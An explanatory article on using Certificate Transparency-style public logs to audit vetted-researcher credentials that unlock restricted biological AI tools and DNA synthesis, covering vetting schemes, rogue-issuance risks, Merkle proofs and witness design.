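# Public transparency logs for auditing issued researcher credentials

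## What are researcher credentials, and what could go wrong when they are issued?

A researcher credential is a signed digital statement that a scientist, identified by a real name or a pseudonym, has passed a check and may use a stated kind of restricted capability. The credential's scope is what it permits, which might be the use of an AI model that answers detailed questions about pathogens, a tool for designing proteins, or a DNA order that a supplier would otherwise refuse. A vetting body checks the scientist and signs the credential. A provider is the company or laboratory that accepts the credential and opens its service to the scientist. Usually a sponsor institution (a university, company or institute) vouches for the scientist, and an overseer, such as a regulator or an appointed auditor, may have the right to examine the vetting body's work.

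Each provider mostly does its own vetting. A shared vetting body could vet researchers once for many providers, but every provider relying on it would then accept any mistaken or corrupt approval. One proposed safeguard is a public list of every credential issued, which nobody could alter unnoticed. It would be modelled on Certificate Transparency, the system that opened website certificates to public inspection. As of early October 2026, no organisation appears to have announced such a list for researchers, or a shared vetting body to supply it. The risks at issuance therefore have to be inferred from existing vetting schemes and two technical designs.

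### Why providers hold some capabilities back

Much biological and chemical knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same technique can help make a medicine or a weapon. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a work on AI systems that carry out research, sees the particular danger in a single automated system that searches the literature, plans the experiment, orders the materials and runs the laboratory equipment. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that general-purpose AI systems can provide laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to biological and chemical weapons. How much this raises the real-world risk remains quite uncertain, because information alone does not remove the practical barriers to producing an effective weapon.

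*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that blocking dangerous outputs and leaving everything else open works poorly in biology. Users can get around keyword filters. Homology searches, which compare a new sequence with known ones, find known pathogens but miss designs that don't resemble any known sequence. No current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether a protein will be harmful. Influenza vaccine researchers also have legitimate reasons to generate sequences that look like viral proteins. A strict filter would block their work, and one loose enough to allow it would also let through people who intend harm. The paper therefore proposes checking the user as well as the output.

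OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. The programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still refuse to help with weaponisation.

### How vetted scientists obtain exceptions

OpenAI's application forms show what a single provider requires when it vets applicants on its own. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers organisations that want to use the company's mainline models for biology. The applicant must supply a verifiable identity, an affiliation, proof of authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It must also warrant that it has channels for reporting misconduct, baseline measures against insider threats (such as periodic access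 reviews and, where appropriate, background checks), and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion. Much of this relies on the applicant's own word, and although a false answer breaches the contract, OpenAI can act on the breach only afterwards.

OpenAI has stricter access rules for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, which launched in April 2026. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* form adds a government ID check after submission, and it requires the organisation to admit only people with a defined, approved need and to withdraw access promptly. OpenAI approves organisations,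 and the approval determines which workspaces and products each one can use, as *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains; academic laboratories at US universities apply through a separate plan. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on the institution to know its own people. The permission is tied to an OpenAI account, so a DNA-synthesis company that receives an order from the same scientist has to start its own review.

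In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more general scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and matches each level to a kind of user. It also distinguishes between releasing the whole model (code, training data and weights) and providing access through an application programming interface (API), where users send requests to a model that stays on the host's machines. The framework sets stricter requirements for access to the full model because someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards, whereas the host of an API can monitor its use and keep the safeguards in place.

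| Risk level of the tool | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

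A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules is at level 1, while a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave is at level 4.

The checks accumulate as the risk rises. For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, Carter and Butchello suggest an automated check of an email address or phone number and some evidence of affiliation, such as an institutional email address. For a user who must also have a reason, they add a video call or a government ID, and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community: publications, conference attendance, or an ORCID record (a persistent identifier for researchers). For a specific project, the reviewer looks at grant documents or institutional support, or contacts a second person at the institution who knows the plans. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin,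 DNA-synthesis companies often go further and ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval.

These practices are guidance, and the decision depends on the reviewer's good-faith judgement. Evidence of legitimacy also tends to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer organisations and laboratories in the Global South, so the framework's interviewees wanted flexible criteria. That seems fair, but it means reviewers will regularly approve people whose evidence is unusual, and a good forgery may look much like an honest unusual case.

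Feldman and colleagues would move most of the vetting to the sponsoring institution, borrowing from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. A researcher would apply through their home institution, which would confirm their identity, role and intended use. The host of the tool would keep a list of institutions whose endorsement it accepts. An institution might qualify by having a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight or a clean compliance record, and the host would require more for a more dangerous model. An institution could also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar, but its own standing would suffer if that person misused the tool. The host would still screen outputs and watch for behaviour that does not fit the declared purpose.

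Two parts of the proposal come close to a shared vetting body. A third-party organisation could vouch, for a fee, for start-ups without a compliance office, and the federal government would have a role in vetting individual researchers who want the riskiest models. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a registry of users and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that someone expelled by one host cannot simply move to another. This registry helps only after somebody has noticed a violation, so it would not include a person who obtained approval by fraud and has not yet done anything conspicuous.

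### Credentials that a machine can check

None of the schemes above produces a document that a second provider's software could verify. SecureDNA, a system that screens DNA-synthesis orders against a secret database of hazardous sequences, has one for a narrow purpose. Its exemption token lets scientists order a listed sequence when they have good reason to.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe how the tokens get their authority. The SecureDNA Foundation creates three separate root certificates: one for the hierarchy that identifies synthesisers, one for SecureDNA's own servers, and one for exemptions. A certificate ties an identity to a public key. In each hierarchy the holder of the root key signs intermediate certificates, whose holders sign "leaf" certificates, whose holders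 in turn sign tokens. Simplified, every certificate has the form

C = (N, context, Sign_d(M(N, context)))

where N is the name and email address of the subject, and the context holds the subject's public key, a random identifier, the issuer's name and key, and the start and end dates. M is a hash function, which reduces any input to a short fingerprint, and d is the issuer's private key. Software that trusts the root can follow the signatures down to the token.

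A biosafety officer signs the exemption token, which lists the permitted sequences and identifies an authentication device, such as a YubiKey, a small hardware key that produces one-time passcodes. To place an order, the customer sends the sequence, the token and a fresh passcode to the synthesiser. The synthesiser converts the sequence into keyed hashes with the help of separate key servers, then passes the hashes, the token and the passcode to the hazards database. The database server has an authentication service confirm the passcode, then reports whether the sequence is a listed hazard and, if so, whether the token covers it. A token may include a key with which its holder can issue sub-tokens, but a sub-token can cover only some of the original sequences. The Foundation can cancel a token by adding it to a revocation list that it gives to the key servers and the database.

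The SecureDNA token has a very precise scope and is valid only within SecureDNA. By contrast, *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype credential that a scientist can use, after a single review, with an AI tool, a synthesis company's checkout page and a benchtop DNA synthesiser. Ashton Chew of Cornell University built the prototype at a hackathon in April 2026. A human reviewer examines the application and approves some or all of the requested scopes, and the issuer signs the credential, which goes into the scientist's digital wallet.

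When the scientist presents the credential, the provider's software runs its checks in a fixed order. It confirms that the credential has the right format, that the signature is valid and that it trusts the issuer. It looks up the credential and checks a status list no more than five minutes old, refusing access if it cannot reach one. Then it checks the dates, asks the holder to prove possession of the key bound to the credential, and compares the request with the credential's scope. The provider applies its own policy last, and may still send the case to a human. The provider sees a pseudonym, a scope, a trust tier and an expiry date, while the issuer keeps the scientist's file.

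The prototype passed all of Chew's tests, including tests with 8 invented applicants and 22 verification cases. All the data were synthetic, and the evaluation simulated proof of possession, for which a real system would use a passkey. Chew says the checks "are not real-world validation" and do not show whether reviewers would classify real applicants correctly, which every later step depends on. The prototype keeps a tamper-evident audit trail with an entry for each time a provider verifies a credential. An issuance log would need an entry for each time the vetting body signs one, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

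### Five forms of rogue issuance

Rogue issuance means issuing a validly signed credential that the vetting body's rules did not allow. An error, a corrupt employee or an intruder can cause it. It can take at least five forms. This classification is based on reasoning about how vetting works, not on a record of incidents.

Suppose an impostor applies for a credential in the name of a virologist at a well-known university, using a copy of her CV and an email account he controls, and the vetting body binds the credential to his device. The virologist and her publications are real, but the wrong person holds the credential. The applicant could also invent a postdoctoral researcher at the same university. Because the university is real, a hurried reviewer may check only the email domain.

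The applicant might instead invent the institution, with a website, a plausible mission and a few staff profiles. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. If the front had a registered office, a working laboratory and its own biosafety committee, it might satisfy every written rule. Strictly speaking, approving it would then be a failure of the rules, not a rogue issuance.

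A credential may also identify the right person correctly but give her too wide a scope. For example, our virologist might ask for help with influenza vaccines and receive permission for every class of pathogen, because a reviewer ticked the wrong box or took a bribe to tick it. SecureDNA's rule that sub-tokens can only narrow the permissions they inherit doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't check the biosafety officer's original list.

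Lastly, a thief may copy the vetting body's signing key and make credentials without any application. Like the credentials described above, a forged one could carry someone else's name, an invented name, or a scope that no reviewer would grant. But the vetting body may have no file on it, so an honest search of its own records would find nothing wrong.

A provider that checks only the signature accepts all five. As the certificate formula above shows, a valid signature establishes only that someone applied the private key d to a particular name and context, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not establish that the name belongs to a living scientist, that the scientist applied, or that the reviewer followed the rules. In the stolen-key case, the vetting body did not even sign the certificate.

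The further checks in Chew's design offer limited protection against improperly issued credentials. The status list identifies credentials that the issuer has revoked, but an issuer does not revoke a credential it believes is sound. Proof of possession shows that the user holds the bound key, but an impostor passes this check because the vetting body bound the key to his device. The scope check compares the request with the scope in the credential, so if that scope is too wide, the check allows requests that it should refuse. The lookup step could stop a thief who had the signing key but could not write to the issuer's records, but it would not stop a corrupt employee or an intruder who had both the key and write access.

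A correctly issued credential can still be misused. A properly vetted scientist may turn malicious, act under coercion or lend out her device. Feldman and colleagues say that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders, and Chew expresses a similar reservation about portable credentials.

Portability also makes rogue issuance more serious. When each provider does its own vetting, an impostor has to deceive each of them, and any one might call the university and reach the real virologist. With a portable credential, only the vetting body is in a position to make that call. Scientists don't have to hand their file to every company, but each company sees only a pseudonym and a valid signature, which give it very little information for spotting a mistake.

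## How does Certificate Transparency make website certificates auditable?

Web browsers have much the same problem as those providers. When someone visits bank.example, the site presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a public key, and the browser checks the certificate's signature. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms the applicant controls the domain before signing. Browser makers decide which authorities to accept. With few exceptions, a browser will accept a certificate from any of these authorities for any site, so one careless or compromised authority can put almost any site at risk.

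In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used that one to intercept the connections of Gmail users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could identify, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. The attack came to light only in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a forum about a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys to expect from Google's sites. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

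Google's staff would have immediately recognised the certificate as false, but they had no way to see it. Later that year, engineers at Google proposed that authorities publish every certificate they issue. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the protocol. The document is usually known as RFC 6962, its number in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The protocol's logs let the people named in a false certificate find out about it, but the document states that they do not prevent false certificates.

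### From application to public record

Suppose the owner of bank.example applies for a certificate. The authority confirms that she controls the domain and prepares the certificate. The finished certificate should contain evidence that it was logged, but the log must have something to record before it can supply that evidence. So the authority first sends the log a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a "poison" field that makes ordinary software reject it. Laurie and colleagues treat the signature on a precertificate as binding, so an authority that signs a wrong one has broken the rules even if it never issues the final certificate.

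The log's software checks that the signatures lead back to an authority on its list, mainly to keep out spam. It also stores the whole chain of signatures, so the authority cannot later avoid blame. It then returns a logging receipt called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The receipt contains the log's identity, the time, and a signature over that time and the certificate's contents. The authority collects receipts from two or more logs and puts them inside the final certificate.

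When a visitor arrives, the browser verifies the receipts with the logs' public keys. It already has these keys, so it doesn't need to contact a log and the check causes no network delay. If there are too few valid receipts, the visitor sees an error page. A thief with an authority's signing key can still make a certificate in secret, but browsers will reject it unless it has the required receipts, which he can get only by submitting it to public logs.

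The owner of bank.example then has to watch those logs or pay somebody to do it. A party that reads every new entry is called a monitor. Its software fetches the new entries, checks that they match the log's latest signed summary, and searches them for particular domain names. This is a lot of data for a small bank to handle. SSLMate, which sells this service, keeps a copy of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*. If the owner sees a certificate she never requested, she can ask the authority to revoke it. The protocol leaves revocation to the owner and the authority, and a logged certificate can still go unnoticed.

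### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, a structure made entirely of hashes, lets a log's readers check that nobody has edited its entries. If the entries were in an ordinary database, readers would have to trust the operator.

Certificate Transparency computes its fingerprints with SHA-256, a hash function that always outputs 32 bytes. Changing a single letter of the input produces an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

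Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7. The log's software first hashes each entry with a zero byte in front of it, where ‖ means "followed by":

h0 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d0)

It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair with a one byte in front:

h01 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h0 ‖ h1)

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Four pairs give h01, h23, h45 and h67. Joining those in pairs gives h0123 and h4567, and joining these two gives the root, the single hash at the top.

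```
                     root
                /            \
           h0123              h4567
          /     \            /     \
       h01       h23      h45       h67
       / \       / \      / \       / \
     h0   h1   h2   h3  h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The log signs the root, the number of entries and the time together in a summary called the tree head. The tree head commits the log to its entire content, because changing one letter of d2 would change h2, then h23, then h0123, and finally the root.

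Suppose an auditor has the certificate d5 and the tree head, and wants to know whether d5 is in the log. She needs only an inclusion proof, not the other seven entries. The proof here consists of three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123.

| Hash supplied by the log | What the auditor computes |
|---|---|
| None | h5, from the certificate d5 |
| h4 | h45, from h4 and h5 |
| h67 | h4567, from h45 and h67 |
| h0123 | The root, from h0123 and h4567 |

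If her result equals the root in the tree head, d5 is in the log. To fake the proof for a certificate that is not in the log, someone would have to find a second input with the same hash.

A consistency proof answers a different question: whether a later log still contains everything that an earlier one did, in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head when the log had only four entries. Its root was h0123. The log now has eight entries, and its operator sends her one hash, h4567. She combines it with the h0123 she already had:

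SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

If this equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had deleted or rewritten one of them, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and no value supplied for the right half would make the computed hash match the new root.

Growing from four entries to eight is an unusually simple case because the old tree is exactly half of the new one. Laurie and colleagues also give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. That proof takes four hashes, because the third entry is now paired with the fourth and the auditor has to rebuild both the old root and the new one from smaller subtrees.

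The proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. For a log of n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a proof for a log of that size has at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof can be one hash longer, or 672 bytes. An auditor can therefore check a very large log on a cheap phone without downloading it.

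### What the proofs leave open

An operator cannot remove or change an entry without producing a tree head that fails the consistency check. Anyone can run that check without permission and without relying on the operator's honesty, provided somebody has kept an earlier tree head to compare. If nobody has, an operator could rebuild the whole log and sign the result undetected.

Neither proof shows that an entry is legitimate. A log in 2011 would have accepted the false Google certificate, because someone had signed it with DigiNotar's real key, and the inclusion proof would have been correct. Laurie and colleagues warn that a receipt does not guarantee that a certificate was properly issued, since the domain owner may not have checked the log or the authority may have refused to revoke the certificate. A valid receipt means the owner has had, or will soon have, a chance to object.

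Certificate Transparency also has no short proof that a certificate is absent from a log, because the log's tree keeps entries in order of arrival and has no index by name. The owner of bank.example can quickly verify that her own certificate is in the log, but to be sure that no other certificate names her site, she or her monitor must read every entry.

Logs can't correct honest mistakes either. In September 2025, a software bug put incorrect data into a log run by IPng, at two positions among more than four million. IPng could not correct the two entries without breaking the tree, so it had to retire the log and open a replacement. An authority that depends on a single log would have to stop issuing certificates when that log is retired, which is one reason to collect receipts from several.

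### Late entries and split views

In the original protocol, the log returns its receipt immediately and adds the certificate to the tree later, within the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours. Authorities therefore do not have to wait, but an attacker can use a false certificate for up to a day before any monitor can see it.

Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded the limit. Aas writes for Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that is both a certificate authority and a log operator. Browser makers can stop accepting a log that exceeds the limit, which disrupts everyone who relied on its receipts.

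An operator may also break the promise on purpose, by signing a receipt for a false certificate and never adding it to the tree. A browser that checks only the signature would accept the receipt. To catch the omission, someone who has seen the certificate in use must request an inclusion proof after the merge delay has passed. If browsers did this directly, they would reveal to the log which sites their users visit. Laurie and colleagues therefore suggest asking a trusted auditor, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* describes a later version of this idea, SCT auditing, which checks certificates that people have encountered on the web.

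A more elaborate deception is the split view, in which a log's operator shows different contents to different readers. In the eight-entry example, a dishonest operator could build two trees. One would have a false certificate for bank.example at d5, and the operator would show that tree to anyone checking the certificate. The other would have a harmless entry at d5, and the operator would show only that tree to the owner's monitor. Each tree would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks as long as the operator kept the two audiences apart.

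The protocol addresses this through gossip, in which everyone who checks the log exchanges tree heads with everyone else. Here the two groups would discover that their tree heads for eight entries have different roots. Both tree heads carry the log's signature, so together they prove misconduct to any third party, and the operator cannot claim that someone forged them. Laurie and colleagues left the method of exchange to a later document, which the IETF never completed as a standard. The lack of a standard matters because gossip works only if the two groups are in contact, and an attacker who controls a victim's network may be able to prevent that.

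A witness is an independent party that checks a log's tree heads before readers accept them. It remembers the last tree head it approved for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new tree head and a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the proof is correct. Readers ignore any tree head without enough countersignatures, so they don't need to contact one another to compare tree heads.

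Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a tree only if at least k of them have countersigned it. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting trees, while a corrupt one may sign both. To collect k signatures on each tree, the operator needs at least 2k − n corrupt witnesses. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the operator must corrupt three. With a threshold of three, one is enough. A threshold of two offers no protection, since the operator can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to another two.

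According to Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* for Chrome, the company tests whether a log is append-only and consistent "from every point of view" before accepting it, and its monitoring system regularly queries the log afterwards. Chrome does not require witness signatures. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes the monitoring system, which checks inclusion, consistency and availability, some of it almost in real time. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

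Chrome also requires receipts from logs with different operators, so two operators would have to collude to get a hidden certificate past it. This seems a reasonable substitute for witnesses on the web, where several organisations run logs and a browser maker with a large staff watches them. A smaller system with a single log would have neither advantage.

### The rules on receipts in 2026

According to Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, the general requirement applies to certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires two receipts for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from logs run by at least two operators. At least one receipt embedded in the certificate must come from a log that Chrome still accepts. The others may come from logs that have since been retired, so sites don't immediately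 break when a log they used closes.

Apple asks for the same numbers of receipts and limits how many from one operator may count (*Apple's Next CT Policy Update*). Firefox began requiring receipts much later, on desktop with version 135 in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and on Android with version 145 (MDN, *Certificate Transparency*). For about seven years, Firefox users could therefore reach sites whose certificates Chrome would have refused for lack of receipts.

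Until recently, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, although Chrome would refuse it. Since June 15, 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to record every precertificate in at least one accepted log before issuing the certificate itself. One effect, described in DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*, is that the company's customers have been unable to opt out of logging since June 1. An authority that fails to log a precertificate now breaks the rules even if no browser ever encounters the certificate. The rule still depends on the authority's compliance, so the browser's refusal of unlogged certificates remains the real protection against an intruder.

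Chrome receives a new list of accepted logs every day. If a copy of the browser goes 70 days without an update, it stops enforcing the receipt rules and will accept an unlogged certificate. Google set this limit because it wants new logs to become usable within a predictable time without cutting off people who have old software.

Differences between the lists can also make certificates fail. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes authorities that used receipts from two new DigiCert logs, which Chrome already accepted but Apple did not. Certificates that relied on either log failed on Apple's platforms, although nothing was wrong with the certificates or the logs.

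### From databases to static files

The volume of certificates has outgrown the original design. Aas says that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Let's Encrypt stored the entries of its RFC 6962 logs in relational databases, and the logs cost nearly seven figures a year to run in the cloud. Each log was split by period into pieces of 7 to 10 terabytes, and a test log failed when it reached a 16-terabyte database limit. Monitors that tried to download everything overloaded the servers, so operators imposed rate limits, which slowed the monitors down. This was a serious weakness because a transparency log loses much of its value when people cannot read it quickly.

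In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed static logs as an alternative to the RFC 6962 interface, in which a server computes a separate answer to every request for a proof. A static log publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each holding 256 hashes or 256 certificates. Readers download a few tiles and assemble the proof themselves. Full tiles never change, so cheap storage and caching services can deliver them to any number of readers.

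Static logs also change what a receipt means. The log software holds each submission briefly, assigns it a position in the tree, and only then returns a receipt containing that position. Authorities wait slightly longer for the receipt, but the log no longer builds up a day's worth of certificates that it has promised to add. Google's log policy allows static logs a merge delay of at most one minute. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025), who works on Certificate Transparency for Chrome, explains that the limit is not zero because a log might assign the position a moment before publishing the files, and caches can add further delay. DeBlasio says the aim is for entries to be retrievable in near-real-time.

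Chrome began taking applications from static logs in April 2025, but it still required each certificate to have one receipt from an RFC 6962 log, in case the new software failed or monitors could not yet read the new format. By November, three operators were running static logs that Chrome had accepted, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement. Chrome's policy no longer includes it.

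Let's Encrypt moved faster. In *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, McPherrin (2025) reported in December that its old logs were closing to new entries and that many certificate authorities were already using the static logs that replaced them. Aas had set the old logs' final shutdown for February 28, 2026. But the older type has not disappeared. In July 2026, Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Google 'Argon2026h1' log* still listed Google's log with the RFC 6962 interface.

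### Merkle Tree Certificates

A larger change is in preparation because quantum computers might one day break the signatures that certificates now use. A current signature can be as short as 64 bytes, while a replacement made with ML-DSA-44, a standard quantum-resistant method, takes 2,420 bytes. The signatures on two receipts would grow from 128 bytes to 4,840. A site sends these, along with the authority's own signatures, whenever a browser opens a new connection.

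*Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the logging into the certificate. The authority places its certificates in a Merkle tree and signs the tree, so one signature can cover many certificates. The site then presents an inclusion proof, which consists of short hashes and stays small whatever signature method the authority uses. If the browser already has a recent, trusted summary of the tree, the site can leave out the signatures. This shorter form works only with up-to-date browsers and with certificates old enough to appear in the summary.

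Merkle Tree Certificates also remove the separate receipt. Today an authority can sign a certificate that looks usable and log it later or never, and the browser has to notice that the receipt is missing. A Merkle Tree Certificate is valid only as part of a tree. It still does not show whether the right person applied for it, and someone still has to read the entries.

This work is still in progress. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced Chrome's programme in February, and an IETF working group has adopted the proposal. The July version, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), is a working draft that expires in January 2027. Google and Cloudflare, which delivers a large share of web traffic, are testing the design on real connections. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) considers the core design settled and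 expects the tests to last through 2026, with Google starting to build the new public system in 2027.

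## How would the same design work for researcher credentials?

ETSI, a European standards body, reports in *Requirements on a Certificate Transparency (CT) Ecosystem* (2026) that only websites use Certificate Transparency so far. Anyone building a log for researcher credentials would have to rely largely on analogy with the web, plus a few designs for digital identity wallets and university diplomas.

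Most of the roles carry over.

| On the web | For researchers | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Vetting body | It judges a person's legitimacy, which is harder to check than control of a domain |
| Domain owner | Scientist and sponsor institution | Each knows part of what a monitor needs to know |
| Browser | Provider's software | It opens a restricted service, not a web page |
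| Browser maker | No obvious counterpart | Somebody has to set one rule for all providers |
| Log operator, monitor, witness | The same roles | Nobody performs them yet |

The scientist and her institution would share the domain owner's role. The scientist knows whether she applied and what she asked for, and the institution knows whether it employs her and supports the project. The browser maker's role is harder to fill because the providers would be AI companies, hosts of design tools and DNA-synthesis firms, each with its own software, and no one company could update all of it.

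### From approval to first use

Suppose a virologist applies for access to a protein-design tool for her work on influenza vaccines. The vetting body checks her identity, her university confirms her post and project, and a reviewer approves the scope. The vetting body then signs the credential and submits it to the log. The log's software checks that the signature comes from an accepted vetting body, adds the entry to the tree and publishes a new tree head. Parts of this software exist in *Verifiable Credential Transparency* (2023), an open-source package that adapts the RFC 6962 log to digital credentials and lets the operator list the issuers it supports.

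The logging receipt could be simpler than it is for web certificates. Certificate authorities need precertificates because they put the receipts inside the finished certificate. A scientist's digital wallet can hold the credential and the receipt as two files, so the vetting body can log the finished credential. With only a few new entries a day, the log can add each one before it replies. The receipt can then be an inclusion proof, which is stronger than a signed promise to add the entry later.

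The virologist presents both files to the provider. The provider's software checks the inclusion proof against a tree head that witnesses have countersigned. The software has to hash the whole credential, including the scope and the holder's key. If it only looked up an entry number, a corrupt employee could log a harmless influenza credential and give an impostor a second one with the same number and a much wider scope. The provider then runs the other checks in Chew's prototype.

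A plain entry, with nothing hidden, might contain the following. The example is invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Issue | Distinguishes a new credential from a renewal, change or revocation |
| Credential number | A random identifier | Connects later events to this credential |
| Holder | Name and ORCID record | Lets the scientist find credentials in her name |
| Holder's key | Fingerprint of the key on her phone | Reveals a credential tied to somebody else's device |
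| Sponsor institution | Her university | Lets the university compare the entry with its own records |
| Scope | Protein design for influenza vaccines | Shows what providers will allow |
| Validity | November 1, 2026 to October 31, 2027 | Shows when access ends without a renewal |
| Related entry | None | Points to the credential that this one renews or derives from |
| Review file | Hash of the vetting file | Prevents the vetting body from quietly rewriting the file |
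| Issuer | Vetting body's name and signature | Shows who is answerable |

The log's software would add the entry's position and time. The hash of the review file, which the web's design does not include, would help reveal the use of a stolen key. A thief could put any 32 bytes in that field, but the vetting body could not then produce a matching file when an overseer asked for it.

A log entry for a researcher credential would contain far more about a person than a website certificate does. Fasllija argues in *Design Considerations of Ex-post TETs for Credential Transparency* that a log therefore cannot publish personal credentials in full, and proposes blinded entries instead.

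### Every provider has to refuse unlogged credentials

Suppose a thief copies the vetting body's signing key and makes a credential in the virologist's name, tied to his own phone. A provider that checks only the signature will admit him, and the log will contain no trace of the forgery. A provider that also demands an inclusion proof will turn him away unless he submits the forgery to the log, where the virologist and her university can find it. To get in without logging it, he would also have to corrupt the log's operator and enough witnesses.

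Most of the protection against a stolen key therefore comes from refusing unlogged credentials. Without that refusal, logging would be voluntary, and a thief would not log the credentials they issued with the key.

If even one provider doesn't check receipts, a thief can secretly use an unlogged credential there, and the other providers' checks won't stop him. The harm depends on what that provider offers. A host of low-risk prediction tools might give him little, whereas a DNA-synthesis company could send him the material he wants. The rule requiring receipt checks would therefore need to cover providers of the most dangerous services first.

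A provider that signs up to the rule may still fail to follow it, because its software has a bug or an engineer has switched off a check that blocks paying customers. An overseer could test for this by requesting a harmless service with a validly signed but unlogged credential and seeing which providers accept it. The test would be cheap and would not require access to anyone's source code.

Providers also have to decide what to do when they cannot obtain a recent tree head. Badly outdated copies of Chrome stop enforcing its receipt rules, because a browser that refused most of the web would be useless. A provider of restricted biological tools can be stricter. Chew's prototype already refuses access when it cannot fetch a fresh status list, and the same choice seems right for tree heads. It would be inconvenient for the owner of a benchtop DNA synthesiser in a laboratory without an internet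 connection, who would have to load new tree heads by hand.

### Renewals, changes and revocations

A credential should expire after perhaps a year, so that the vetting body has to check again whether the scientist still has the same job and project. A renewal is a new credential, with new dates, a new receipt and a log entry that points to the old one.

Changes between renewals need log entries too. Suppose the virologist's credential covers influenza vaccines, and in March a corrupt employee extends it to every class of pathogen. If providers look up the scope in the vetting body's database, the employee can make the change there, and the log will still show the narrower scope from November. It is safer to keep the scope inside the signed credential, so that any change requires a new credential and a new entry.

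The log also needs to cover changes to keys. People lose phones, so the vetting body will need a way to connect an existing credential to a new device. An impostor who talks the help desk into doing this gets a virologist's access without a new application. Unless the vetting body logs the replacement key, the public record will still show a valid credential.

Certificate Transparency does not record revocations. A log entry shows that an authority issued a certificate, but the browser has to find out elsewhere whether it is still valid. There are good reasons to log revocations of researcher credentials. A vetting body that answers each provider privately could tell one that a credential is valid and another that it is not. It could also suspend a credential after a complaint and later restore it without telling the person who complained. If somebody misused a credential, investigators would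 need to know when it was revoked, and a log entry would prevent the vetting body from backdating the revocation.

Delegated tokens, such as SecureDNA's sub-tokens, should be logged only when they give access to someone other than the credential holder. If the virologist makes a narrower token for a single order and keeps it on her own device, the log already shows that she has broader access, and logging each such token would publish a record of her orders. But if she makes the token for a visiting student, someone the vetting body never checked gains access while the log names only the virologist. That token should have its own entry, with the student's key and a pointer to the virologist's credential, and the provider should ask for both receipts. The provider's software can distinguish the two cases by comparing the keys.

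The log also needs to record grants of authority to issue credentials, for the same reason. In a hierarchy like SecureDNA's, an unlogged intermediate issuer would be a bigger gap than an unlogged credential.

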